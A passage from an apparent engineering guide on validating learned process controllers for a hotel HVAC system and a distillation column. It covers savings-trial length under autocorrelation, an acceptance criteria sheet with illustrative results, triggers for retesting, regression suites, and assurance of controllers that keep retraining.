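Ali and colleagues use this relation to plan a trial in which their hotel controller will move the valves. Their figures are a CV of 8.6%, 365 baseline days and an autocorrelation of 0.70, so n′ = 365 × 0.30/1.70 = 64. They want to resolve a 10% saving to within half its size, which means an interval from 5 to 15%. Setting ΔE/E to 0.5 and F to 0.10 gives

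m = [t × 1.26 × 0.086 / (0.5 × 0.10)]² × (365/64.4) × (1 + 2/64.4) = 27.4 × t²

At 68% confidence, the trial takes about 27 days, or four weeks. At 95% it takes 27.4 × 1.96² = 105 days, or 15 weeks. Measuring a 5% saving to within half its size takes four times as long, or about 60 weeks at 95%.

The four-week figure is only a rough estimate of the saving. If the measured saving is 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 20%. A four-week trial of a controller that truly saves 10% has only about an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it saves anything.

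Autocorrelation causes most of the delay. A hotel hosting a large conference uses more energy than predicted one day and probably the next, so the second day adds little new information. With an autocorrelation of 0.70, 27 days of trial carry about as much information as five independent days. Without autocorrelation, reaching 95% confidence would take 18 days instead of 105.

The same persistence helps a trial that alternates controllers daily, because the conference raises energy use under both controllers and its effect largely cancels out. If the correlation between errors fades by the same factor with each extra day, and neither controller's day affects the next, about ten days of alternation would match the precision of the 15-week trial. Ten days cover far too little weather to justify accepting a controller, but reaching the same precision so much sooner is a strong reason to alternate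 where the plant allows it.

The 15 weeks is a planning estimate, and the trial could need more or less time. The hotel baseline's error ranged from 8.6 to 13.1% on later periods, and at 13.1% the trial would need 35 weeks. The baseline also comes from a different hotel than the one where the controller is running in shadow mode. The trial could also be shorter. SBW Consulting describes a refinement that replaces the factor of 1.26 with a smaller one for short trials, which would cut the 15 weeks to about 11. SBW's tests suggest that the formula may overstate the effect of autocorrelation in daily data.

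Tests of such intervals give mixed results. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) cites an earlier study of 537 commercial buildings in which the best method's 95% intervals contained the true annual use only 71% of the time. Some of those buildings may have changed during the study, so Gondian and Thiery ran 90,000 trials on simulated French homes, where they could rule out such changes. The accuracy of the Guideline 14 formula still varied greatly with the autocorrelation.

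Running a longer trial does not correct a biased baseline. A bias like the 7.85% in the hotel's baseline could create or hide most of a 10% saving.

### The acceptance meeting

The acceptance meeting compares the results with the criteria sheet that the owner approved before testing. Here are some of its lines after eight weeks at step 4 of the column's closed-loop sequence, with invented results:

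| Criterion | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with pressure above 1.8 bar | 0 seconds | 0 seconds | Pass |
| Interlock demands | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Correct switches to the fallback | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Pass |
| Mean square error of tray temperature | At most 0.10 °C² | 0.07 °C² | Pass |
| Steam valve travel | At most 18% an hour | 16% an hour | Pass |
| Steam per tonne of feed | At most 194 kg | 188 kg as measured, 196 kg after correcting for the higher feed rate | Fail |
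| Service factor | At least 90% | 93% | Pass |

At 12 tonnes of feed an hour, the incumbent would have used 192 kg of steam per tonne, so the controller saved about 2%, short of the 3% required by the sheet. The sheet requires every performance line to pass, so the controller goes back to step 3, even though 188 is less than 194 and every other line passed. The owner may decide that steadier temperatures are worth having without the full steam saving. Accepting the controller on that basis means changing the sheet under its amendment rule, which restarts the test period.

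The sheet should also say in advance how to treat uncertainty. A reasonable rule is that the corrected estimate must meet the pass mark and its 95% interval must exclude zero saving. Ali and colleagues plan to certify savings only if such an interval excludes zero. They calculate it by repeatedly resampling the data in seven-day blocks, which preserves the autocorrelation between neighbouring days.

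Henze and colleagues want neutral third parties to measure savings, because researchers have an interest in attractive results. Suppliers and project managers have the same interest. The US national laboratory LBNL (2019) lists what a savings claim should document, including the model, plots of both periods, and every non-routine event with the adjustment for it. For the column, those events would include a reboiler cleaning or a week of unusual feed.

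The meeting needs two more lists. The first covers open defects, with a temporary precaution, a responsible person and a date for each. A clock-drift alarm that appears after 9 seconds instead of 5 might be left unfixed for a month, but a defect that affects a hard criterion should block acceptance. The second list covers scenarios that nobody has tested on the real column, such as flooding or cooling water above 18 °C, with the protection that applies to each. The meeting should also discuss the eight weeks without an interlock demand, because they rule out only demand rates above about one every 19 days.

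One named person then signs to accept the remaining risk. This should be someone who can order the controller off and will answer for the consequences, such as the plant manager, and not the project leader. If a committee accepts the risk instead, there is no one person to call when a problem occurs, such as the cooling water reaching 19 °C. The signature should cover one policy file and one set of limits for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

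Results often become public before this stage. Yokogawa, for example, published its Fadhili savings before the detailed evaluation was complete. The announcement mentions changes in ambient conditions but gives no comparison period, correction for feed or confidence interval. The figures may be right, but at an acceptance meeting they could fill only the "as measured" half of the steam line.

### What reopens the tests

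Acceptance applies to a particular controller on a particular plant, and both change. When either does, a workable rule is to restart testing at the earliest stage whose results the change puts in doubt, then repeat the later stages. The later stages can be shorter if the change barely affects what they measure.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Every test of the old policy | Simulator |
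| New software or a DCS update, with the same policy | Signals, timing and fallback | HIL bench |
| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | Scaling and input range, plus the savings baseline if it is a meter | HIL bench, then a week in shadow mode |
| Replaced steam valve | Size and delay of the valve's effect, and sticking | Closed loop at step 1 if a step test gives values inside the tested range; otherwise the simulator |
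| Feed outside the tested range | Behaviour with that feed | Simulator, with the controller in shadow mode while the feed lasts |
| Turnaround | Most of the plant's responses and the savings baseline | Step tests and simulator checks, then shadow mode |
| Drift in inputs or prediction error | Unknown until somebody finds the cause | Hand over to the incumbent, then follow the row for the cause |
| Upset that the controller handled badly or no test covered | The scenario table | Simulator, with the recorded upset added |

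The plant's management-of-change procedure will not catch all of these changes. A new steam valve of the same model counts as a replacement in kind and needs no review, yet it may stick less than the old one and respond differently to small commands. The maintenance planner therefore needs a list of the equipment the controller depends on.

No work order records drift, so software has to detect it. One check compares each input with the range covered in testing. Another runs a frozen prediction model beside the controller and raises an alarm if, say, its hour-ahead temperature error stays at twice the accepted value for three days. Redundant measurements are better still. Luo and colleagues compared the temperature of the water leaving a chiller with the temperature in the shared pipe downstream when only that chiller was running. The readings should nearly agree, so a growing gap revealed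 sensor drift.

### A regression suite for the column

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a team repeats after every change to find anything that has stopped working. For the column, it could contain:

- every upset in the scenario table, and every plausible failure that the search programs found
- the 64 combinations of simulator errors
- the interface faults from the HIL bench and the 20 forced switches to the fallback
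- the 500 logged rows that check whether a colder tray always leads to more steam
- a month of recorded plant data, with a review of the largest differences from the previous version
- every real upset since the controller went into service

A new version should not pass if it fails any test that the old one passed, even if its average score is better. Some test scenarios should stay hidden from the developers, because a team that retrains the controller until it passes the suite will gradually fit it to the suite.

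Small tests of cause and effect are also useful. Luo and colleagues found that their model often ignored the proposed actions but still predicted energy use well, because the old controller had rarely varied its actions. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this problem, so the team wrote tests that changed one setting, such as a chiller's temperature setpoint, by 0.5 °F in each direction and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected.

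### Controllers that keep learning after handover

If a controller must be tested again after every retraining, one that retrains nightly will never finish its tests. The hotel system would come close to this in live use. At two o'clock each morning it makes up to 10,000 updates to its policy, scores the result and can put the new policy file into service automatically. Restoring an old version only requires copying a file back.

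When a controller is retrained daily, an automatic gate has to catch nearly every harmful version. Suppose one candidate in 20 is harmful and the tests catch 95% of those. With 365 candidates a year, about one harmful version would still go live annually. A year without incidents would give little evidence about any single version, as in the cooling trials with daily retraining.

A test that compares each version only with the one before can also miss gradual change. A policy that shifts its valve commands by 1 percentage point a night in the same direction has moved 28 points after four weeks. Ali and colleagues guard against this by measuring the distance from one fixed earlier policy. They also limit how far a single corrupt reading can move their temperature forecaster, which recovered from three sudden spikes within nine five-minute cycles in a replay. This limit protects less well against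 a thermometer that drifts slightly every day, because each reading looks acceptable.

Continuous learning also complicates the savings baseline. Ali and colleagues plan to refit theirs every quarter, using only days when the original controls ran the building. Including days run by the learned controller, when energy use is lower, would lower the baseline and understate the saving. But if the learned controller runs every day, there are no new data for the baseline. Running the original controls on a few scheduled days each month would supply those data and test the fallback.

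The most directly relevant guidance on such changes is DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), which covers how to show that a system meets its case-specific requirements throughout its life. When it launched the practice, DNV (2023) warned that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that normally lasts three to five years. The warning fits a controller that learns from every reading. It is too strong for a frozen controller, which new data do not alter, although they may show that the plant has changed.

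DNV (2026) repeats that one-time assurance is insufficient for AI in safety-critical industrial processes. The paper it announces, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, attributes this partly to learning and frequent updates. DNV's *AssuranceOps* proposes building assurance checks into the automated cycle that retrains and releases a model. Hafver's (2025) presentation, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* ("A framework for safe use and quality assurance of AI"), acknowledges that experience with assuring such systems is limited.

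The requirements in DNV's practice are case-specific, so a plant still has to decide for itself what should trigger a retest. The practice also does not cover assurance of an organisation's management systems and work processes, which would include deciding who may release a new version and who can refuse it.

For the column, the cautious arrangement is to let the learner train at any time on a separate computer with no write access. At most once a quarter, the team freezes a candidate, runs the full regression suite on it, and puts it through shadow mode and the closed-loop steps. The person who signed for the previous version then decides whether the new one replaces it.
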